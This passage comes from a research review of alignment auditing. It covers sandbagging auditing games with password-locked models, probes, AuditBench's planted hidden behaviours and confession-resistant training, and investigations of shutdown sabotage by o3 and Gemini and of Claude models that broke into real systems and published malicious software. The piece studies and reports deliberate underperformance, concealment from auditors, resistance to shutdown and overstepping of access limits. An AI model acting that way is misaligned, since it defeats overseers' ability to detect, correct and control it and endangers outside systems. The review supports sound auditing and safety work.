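Such oddities can be useful to an operator, because a model that keeps repeating a failed command has a fault worth fixing, whatever the reason. The same behaviour misleads an overseer unless she can connect it to an intention. Two of the five models in this game were sandbaggers, and where sandbagging is rarer, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the accusations.

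### What the probes got right

The blue team also trained linear probes to detect deception on true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character. The team then applied each probe to the model's test answers.

Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers entered Cedar's password and found that the scores were lower when it was not sandbagging. The difference remained when they controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probes were not just detecting wrong answers. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, where scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well.

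The best evidence from the first phase therefore pointed to the model that the team recommended for deployment. The team set this evidence aside because the probes had also raised alarms that the team could not resolve.

Baobab's habits of using double negatives and repeating options set off its probe. The red team had chosen these habits partly because it had seen them do this in other models. The blue team could see which words were responsible, but it had no good way to remove their effect and check whether any sign of deception remained. Maple's probe scores were high compared with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

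Oak's probe did not work at all. The team discovered this when they instructed Oak to underperform and the probe's scores did not rise as Oak's test results fell. This check kept the team from relying on a broken tool, and other overseers could run the same check on any model that follows the instruction.

Even when a probe passed such a check, the team did not know whether it had found deception or something that happened to accompany it. The team also needed evidence that a referee could follow, and a raised score does not show what raised it. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at the words that triggered the probes would have made the team more confident, but that indisputable evidence would have been hard to get.

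The rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors, so the probes were not tested against this stronger attack, which a dishonest developer would be free to use. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom write that they do not know why Oak's probe failed completely while Baobab's only produced false alarms, even though both models had the same verbal habits.

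### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct demonstration from a test, written by a stronger model. It repeated the training many times on that example and kept the version that improved most. The team did not have time to train Yew.

This raised Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocked, and they rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test. The researchers later found that one demonstration raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, so both sandbaggers recovered their full performance.

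However, sound models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to accuse it. The trusted public model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Keeping the best of many versions also makes some improvement likely in any model.

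Even when a model really was sandbagging, its improvement was a poor measure of how much ability it had been hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain probably came from something it learned from the demonstration.

Taylor and Bloom trace the problem to the way the researchers built the sandbaggers. A password-locked model does better in some circumstances than in others, but so does a model that isn't sandbagging if nobody has found the best way to prompt it. A large gain after training shows that a model could do better than it had been doing, but not whether it was holding back on purpose.

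This may not matter for a capability test, because a gain in a sound model is also welcome. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training models this way before testing them. Similarly, an operator repairing an accidental fault doesn't need to know whether there was a motive behind it.

An overseer still has reason to detect sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways. Training that restores its score on one test would not fix that other deception, and the overseer would not know to look for it.

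The training has limits even as a remedy. When the researchers trained Cedar on a science question, its hacking score rose by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, did not improve at hacking when trained on other tests. Evaluators would therefore need a correct demonstration of the task on which a model is sandbagging, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

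Results from two password-locked models, both built from the same public model, don't show that one demonstration would work on every sandbagger. A model that reasons about its situation might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then hold back elsewhere.

### Methods tried after the answers were known

After the game, the researchers tried several methods the blue team had not used. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging flagged Cedar on some tests but did not catch Oak. The researchers also added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding back performance. This raised performance by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

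Sparse autoencoders gave more intriguing results. Some of the most active components in Cedar and Oak had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which would fit a model that was withholding its best work. But in the public model that both came from, before anyone trained it to sandbag, the most active component on the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. A blue team that saw this in an unknown model might well have accused it of sandbagging.

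These results are weaker evidence than blind results because the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who knows that Cedar is a sandbagger can pick out the component about incorrect information from thousands of others and treat it as a discovery. The researchers also knew that Maple was sound when they found the set of conversations that cleared it.

They also had ready-made sparse autoencoders for the public model behind both sandbaggers. The blue team could not use these because it was not allowed to find out which model that was, and training new ones would have taken a lot of time. Taylor and colleagues remain divided over whether the method would have helped. The later result on Oak's hacking score is somewhat stronger evidence, because the blue team had chosen that method while blind and lacked only the time to apply it.

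### How much of the gap is due to concealment

| | Overt-saboteur audit | Final sandbagging game |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Harmful acts, mostly in Anthropic's work | Test scores below true ability |
| Models | Five versions of one Claude model | Five models from four public ones |
| Sound models | Erratic by accident | Some with habits meant to cause suspicion |
| Tools | Automated agent, transcripts, written reasoning, prefilling | Transcripts, prompting and probes, then training |
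| Auditors | One person with experience of real audits | A small team |
| Human time | 2 hours | 160 hours, then 80 more |
| Correct verdicts | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 |

How hard a flaw is to detect may depend as much on the kind of flaw as on any attempt to hide it. One transcript can be enough to show that a model disabled a safety monitor. Sandbagging can be hard to recognise even when nobody has tried to disguise it, because a weaker model might give the same wrong answers honestly.

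The trial game offers a closer comparison because Tarun and Beren came from the same public model and the same team examined them in the same 40 hours. The team gave 91% to Tarun, whose mistakes looked deliberate, and 49% to Beren, whose mistakes looked natural. This suggests that disguise helped Beren, but the team also had another clue about Tarun, which held back only on programming. Tarun beat the trusted model by about 30 points on hacking but only matched it on programming.

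Cedar gives the firmest evidence about concealment. The blue team searched its transcripts at length and found nothing suspicious, so a model can hide an ability without leaving signs that a capable team would notice in its output. But concealment by the dishonest models cannot explain the false accusations against Baobab, Maple and Yew. Those happened because the red team made honest models look odd, and investigators had no reliable way to tell an odd model from a dishonest one.

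It is also unclear which side the game favoured. Taylor and Bloom note that its sandbaggers, which had no need to reason in writing about holding back, may not have internally represented themselves as sandbagging, which would give white-box tools less to find. But training a model directly to sandbag may leave unusually strong traces in its activations.

More games with more teams would help separate these explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier game, from 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a model. But people who have learnt the answers cannot play the same game again, so researchers need new auditors each time they change one condition and keep the rest the same.

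### Debugging methods against a red team

Neither audit used feature attribution, the operator's usual tool for image classifiers. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tried it against a red team in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

The red team trained pairs of classifiers to sort small photographs into ten categories. In each pair, one classifier also learnt to answer "truck" whenever a red triangle appeared in the corner. On ordinary photographs, the two differed in accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The blue team was given access to both and had to identify the faulty one, so guessing would be right half the time.

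| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Adversarial test, with a hint about trucks | 100% |
| Adversarial test, no hint | 82% |
| Integrated Gradients | 11 of 15 |
| Comparison of internal components | 9 of 15 |
| Random noise added to the images | 58% |

The adversarial test changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction pushes the classifier towards a chosen category. The blue team expected the faulty model to be easier to push, and across 50 pairs it usually was. A hint that trucks were unusually common in the faulty model's training data let the team test only that category.

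The evidence for the debugging methods is much weaker. Someone guessing would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, and at least 9 about 30% of the time. The team also applied Integrated Gradients by picking the model whose attributions had the higher average error and variance across many images, whereas an engineer would normally look at heat maps. When the team instead used the attributions to decide which pixels to remove and compared how the two models' predictions changed, it was right in 8 of 15 cases, no better than chance.

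None of the methods revealed the triangle. The adversarial test could identify the faulty model, but the altered images had no visible pattern that explained the fault. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients to an image that already contained the triangle, the corner stood out in both models, though more strongly in the faulty one. Heat maps had likewise highlighted the hospital tag even in a model that did not rely on it.

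An overseer who can reject a faulty model may only need to know which model is faulty, while an operator needs to know what to repair. But an overseer rarely has a nearly identical model she knows is sound, or even a pair in which exactly one model is faulty.

Few of these methods carried over to language models. In one round, the red team gave a model hidden instructions containing a user's personal details and told it not to reveal them. The blue team recovered the full instructions in one of ten attempts by prompting alone, without a hint. In another round, the model had been trained to promote a brand of laundry detergent. Gradient attribution, probes and comparisons of internal components produced nothing useful, but the model named the brand in conversations on suitable topics.

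The red team's hints supplied the suitable topics. In one round, the model gave false medical advice. A hint led the blue team to ask for stories about cancer patients, which tended to end happily, but the team still did not work out what the model had learnt. In another round, the model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Comparing how well the two models predicted book titles revealed the gap, but only after a very strong hint. Each round involved a single pair of models, so these results cannot establish that prompting is generally better than white-box tools. They do suggest that auditors of language models can depend as much on knowing where to look as the engineer with the X-ray classifier did.

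## Automated audits that compare tools on planted behaviours

Unlike a person, a language model agent can audit the same model many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can change its tools and compare the success rates. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on the auditing game in which three of four human teams had found a hidden objective. With chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, the agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%.

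One game cannot show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench therefore tries 13 sets of tools on 56 models.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the setting. One copy gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

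Half of the models learnt their behaviour from conversations and half from invented documents. They were also trained not to confess to it, by one of two methods. In the lighter method, the model only imitated replies with the admissions removed. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two sources with the two methods gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

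In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any training against confessing, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. KTO lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target and add to the target's instructions, and in most runs it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it has to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. Each set of tools gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 in total.

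This scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty and is told that the target has a planted behaviour. All 56 models have one, so the benchmark measures misses but not the false alarms that troubled investigators in the sandbagging game.

The models also had a fault that nobody had planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan the audit transcripts for odd behaviour, they found targets that continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost always with KTO-trained models. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, where an average of 11% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. In the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.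 Reading the outputs was enough to start this typical piece of debugging. The figures below come from the revised paper, whose success rates replace those in the blog post.

### Which tools helped

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
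| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box: prefilling, text completion and user sampling. In text completion the target continues raw text, and in user sampling it writes the user's message. None of the three helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself, but they helped a great deal with scaffolding, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

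Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with the lighter training against confession and in 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model that continues raw text may simply produce more text like its training documents, which in this case described the hidden behaviour. An overseer can't assume that a model was trained on documents describing its flaw.

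The white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the lighter training, they averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, honesty steering, scored 11 points below chat on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained models with the lighter training, the white-box tools made almost no difference. On KTO-trained models, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

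This was also true of the black-box tools. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Some of the white-box tools' success on the easier models may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the lighter training and none of them KTO-trained. But scaffolded text completion was tuned the same way and still worked on document-trained models after KTO, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

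### A model that opposed AI regulation

The most encouraging result for sparse autoencoders came from the model sceptical of AI regulation, in the version that was trained on documents and had the lighter training against confession. The agent identified the behaviour in one run out of 16 using chat alone, and in eight using the sparse autoencoder.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through the target and recorded the 50 most active components at each token. A language model removed components that concerned only grammar or formatting, then removed whole token positions where the remaining components had no common theme. The agent received the rest, which included components about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. It then questioned the target about AI policy until it found that the target opposed regulation of AI in particular.

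In the experiments with people, tools mostly confirmed faults that someone already suspected. Here the agent got its suspicions from the tool and tested them by asking questions.

A gap between one in 16 and eight in 16 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from hundreds of pairings of a model with a tool, and the model was one of the 12 they had used for tuning. Other tools also did better than the sparse autoencoder. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each did so in 15.

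No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's message, exposed the conversation-trained version in 14 of 16 runs. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew whom to impersonate.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model was given all of a tool's output at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge was told the behaviour and decided whether each piece of output pointed to it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Some gap is expected in the second test because the judge was given the answer. The researchers found three reasons for the rest.

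Plain text completion was a useful tool, but agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In document-trained models, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with flattery or animal welfare. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Their success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, but fell from 60 to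 37 of 64 on the model that withholds information to protect animals.

Honesty steering caused more trouble because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated them. If a tool gets confessions from every model, a confession gives an overseer very little evidence of a real fault.

Agents also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is about as close to describing this behaviour as a general list of components could come. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. They also misinterpreted clues in plain English. When Petri's summaries described another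 model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, agents attributed it to sycophancy.

A white-box tool can therefore fail in this benchmark because its output is wrong, because the output is too long and noisy, or because a small model failed to use it effectively. Only the first is a limit on what can be learned from the target's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

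### Better tools and stronger investigators

Later work has changed the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that uses different pairs of examples and adds the vector in a different way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the agent found the planted behaviour in about 83–91% of runs with the new tool, compared with 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% without steering. Scaffolded text completion does about as well on these models. The poor result for honesty steering in the table above therefore applies only to one implementation. It is not yet known how well the new tool would work on the harder, conversation-trained models.

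In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies describe what it has learnt. The adapter also works on copies that were not used to train it. On AuditBench, the standard agent reached 59% with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. Those comparisons use AuditBench's original figures, but the revised rate for text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter may have little or no lead.

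Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on Cedar and Oak, the two sandbaggers from the British game. 33.0% of its responses reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that were not sandbagging. This is a real signal, but the test was not blind, because the researchers had found that adding sandbaggers to the adapter's training improved its performance on these two models, and they report results for the version trained that way.

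The adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted habits in a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 human game. It never revealed the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the system that rated the model during training. An operator could start repairing those 16 habits straight away, but an overseer would still not know the objective.

The adapter works less well for behaviours that were already in the original model. The model reported these in 8–10% of responses, compared with 22–26% for behaviours that entered it after the adapter's training. An overseer may most need the adapter to reveal behaviours from the original model, because they may have only that model and no earlier version known to be sound.

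The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model available, and a better one might close some of the gap. But a strong model can still write a poor report. *how good are slop vestigators* describes MessageBoardAuditBench, a different benchmark, in which models investigate a body of data and report what they find. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing which findings to include. When it was free to write a longer report, it covered six percentage points more of its findings.

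### What the models had learnt to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues call their training against confession adversarial because one model first tries to trick another into admitting its behaviour, in conversations that sometimes include prefilled replies. Nobody trained the AuditBench models to disguise their activations, and nothing suggests that their secrecy served a goal of their own. Many still display the behaviour to anyone who talks to them. For example, the model trained to flatter also flatters the auditor, and has only learnt not to admit that it does so.

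The benchmark therefore tests only concealment in what a model says, whereas an overseer has to allow for a wider range of adversarial behaviour. None of the models learnt to behave well when they recognised an audit, or to evade a probe.

The white-box tools' poor results after KTO are somewhat surprising, since KTO penalised only the models' outputs. One possible explanation is that a model that has learnt to avoid discussing its secret may also represent it less strongly when answering questions meant to draw it out. The tools read the model's activations during those answers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

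Another benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of a model's false statements. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models learnt to explain their rule correctly, some learnt no explanation, and some learnt to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

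| Accuracy of the agent's predictions | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| With the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully, but when it lied, its explanation was slightly worse than none. Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient-based feature attribution, helped in all three cases, and the plain gradient helped somewhat less. Both are debugging tools, and they kept working when the model lied because they measure how each fact affects the decision. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added almost nothing even with truthful models, so lying cannot explain their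 failure. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens's output mostly reflected which fact it was applied to, whether or not the rule used that fact, and that the sparse autoencoder's scores were no better than chance at identifying the facts that mattered.

This is the most direct evidence so far that one tool can serve both users, but the setting favours feature attribution because it has only ten named facts. The gain is also modest, at about four to six points. The models lied only in their explanations, but a dishonest developer could also manipulate the attributions.

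### Traces left by training

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because planting them leaves traces in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference often revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke, the model produced something resembling a cake recipe.

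An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a network can reduce its training error by favouring baking in every context. In support of this, removing the difference from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training texts and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary ones. Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the trace. When the two kinds of text were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject, though some models also learnt the false facts less well. Ordinary chat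 training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

This may help explain the AuditBench results. Half of the conversations used for planting were ordinary chat, while the documents were all about the planted behaviour, and the white-box tools helped on the document-trained models. This link is only suggestive, because Minder and colleagues compared the target with the original model and AuditBench's tools did not.

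Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the method used to train a behaviour into a model affects how well tools detect it, when the behaviour is equally strong. They planted three harmless habits in very small language models, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all versions showed the habit about equally often. Activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens could still succeed on one version and fail on another.

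No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. Models were often harder to interpret when researchers mixed the planted behaviour into the varied data of an ordinary training stage, and generally much harder when they passed it on by training a new model on another model's answers. Real developers train on varied data, and often on other models' output, so success on models with behaviours planted in the usual way probably overstates how well these tools would work in practice.

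A carelessly built test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers check whether a model has learned the planted behaviour but seldom check what else the training has damaged. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another instead of imitating a single answer. The originals had lost some of their ability to chat, and the retrained models recovered much of it. The logit lens also became better at helping the agent recover the hidden rule where general knowledge and chat quality improved most. The damage may therefore partly explain the lens's failure in the table above.

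Wang and colleagues then planted biases in a medical question-answering model, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 versions. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools they tried helped with the race bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The researchers had trained only the answers, so these models had no training to keep the bias out of their reasoning.

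What the tools revealed also correlated with how well a version had kept its original abilities, but the direction varied. A lens on the activations revealed more about the race bias in versions with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in versions that were better at chat. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the loss of ability caused these differences.

Their advice also conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the medical models' written reasoning less like the original model's in every comparison, and these models already had almost no readable trace to remove. A benchmark that builds its models in several ways, such as AuditBench, partly addresses this problem. If a tool works on only one kind of model, its success may depend on how that kind was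 built.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Another way to avoid the problem is to test tools on behaviours that models acquired by themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of these, mostly from real conversations with users. In one, Google's Gemma had to explain a program containing a function that returns a random number. One call to it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

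An agent reads a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates how likely the change is to alter the model's behaviour. This is ordinary debugging of a cooperative model, and it gives an exact test of whether a tool helps. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The result held for investigator models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all much stronger than the one in AuditBench, and even after another model spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

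The tools' output improved some of the agents' answers and worsened others. It usually mentioned both the behaviour and the concept that the edit would change, but rarely how the two were connected. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

In AuditBench, white-box tools were best at suggesting where to look, but this task doesn't test that because the agent starts with a specific suggestion. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model could simply make the change and see what happens. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that tools that helped find planted secrets must also be useful for ordinary debugging.

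One new method has had some success with both planted and natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already tends towards the behaviour should learn it faster than one that does not.

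The first tests of this limited training used five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from sound ones, but the training could, without examples of the instructions that triggered the misbehaviour. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were derived from.

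As a natural case, Kane and colleagues used an openly available Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no sign that the model would lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached when all of them could. The figure for the other two behaviours was zero.

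This is closer to the problem an overseer faces than most of AuditBench is, because the first five models behaved well whenever they had reason to think someone was checking. But the auditor must suspect a particular behaviour before writing examples of it, and also needs a sound model or some unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

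## Incident investigations that must tell a fault from a motive

After a real incident, investigators know what the model did and have to work out why. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may be trying to stay in operation. Investigators don't know at first whether they are debugging a cooperative model or overseeing one that is concealing its motive.

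### Gemini and the shutdown warning

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did it less often.

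In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared two explanations for why models did not allow themselves to be shut down. The models might value their own survival, or they might not know whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown took priority.

The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning for clues. Whenever the instructions had mentioned the shutdown in advance and Gemini still failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. The researchers then varied the setup and ran each version 1,000 times.

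| Version | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but only an immediate request for the next problem counted as compliance. Gemini often tried to submit or save its answers first, so it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%.

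The third version shows that ambiguity mattered, but a model with a mild wish to survive might also obey a firm order. The last two versions test that wish better. A model that cared about surviving should have had more reason to resist when it was about to be replaced by a newer one. It should also have resisted after finishing the maths, when the task no longer gave it a reason to resist. Gemini complied every time, and o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, at least for these exact prompts.

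Gemini may also have realised that the scenario was artificial. In 89% of the runs where it did not comply despite the advance instruction, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Google DeepMind accepts that the models may have understood they were in no danger. It concludes that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild one, and it sees the behaviour mainly as an accident risk.

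Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried those instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that wording mattered, and that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

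A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that ambiguity was the wrong diagnosis. The reader argued that the model works out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and that a clear order merely outweighs this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the reasoning can be confined to the task at hand, and that the results can be explained without a general tendency towards self-preservation. The two largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what it predicts. That disagreement matters more for oversight than for debugging, because an operator can add the missing order to the prompt, while an overseer has to consider the many situations for which nobody has written one.

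The researchers were on an interpretability team, but they needed only black-box tools here. They could change one part of the situation at a time and see which change made the resistance disappear.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In their written reasoning, the models often called what they found a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning as sincere and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

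Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It attributes the incidents to two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

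The investigators read the models' reasoning and interrupted copies of the record to ask the model questions. They also edited the record at chosen points and reran the model from there, much as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had varied their prompt, and applied two white-box tools. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But only these two methods depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, so an overseer would have reason to rank them lower.

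### What Mythos 5 could recognise

In the most serious of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized that the system was real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. So the model was able to recognize such signs but did not apply that ability in context.

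The model's answers also changed during the incident. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, almost none did. The rate then rose to about 40% after the system condensed the long record to save space. A model steadily hiding what it knew would have had no obvious reason to change its answer at that point, so the shift fits a context-dependent belief better than a fixed lie.

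Other answers looked more like concealment. When the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but does not consider the effect large. Calling the note private may also have suggested that there was something to admit. When the investigators asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

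The edited records tested whether the model's stated belief that everything was simulated affected its behaviour. Adding more evidence that the systems were real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it said they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before, so the stated belief does not explain its behaviour well.

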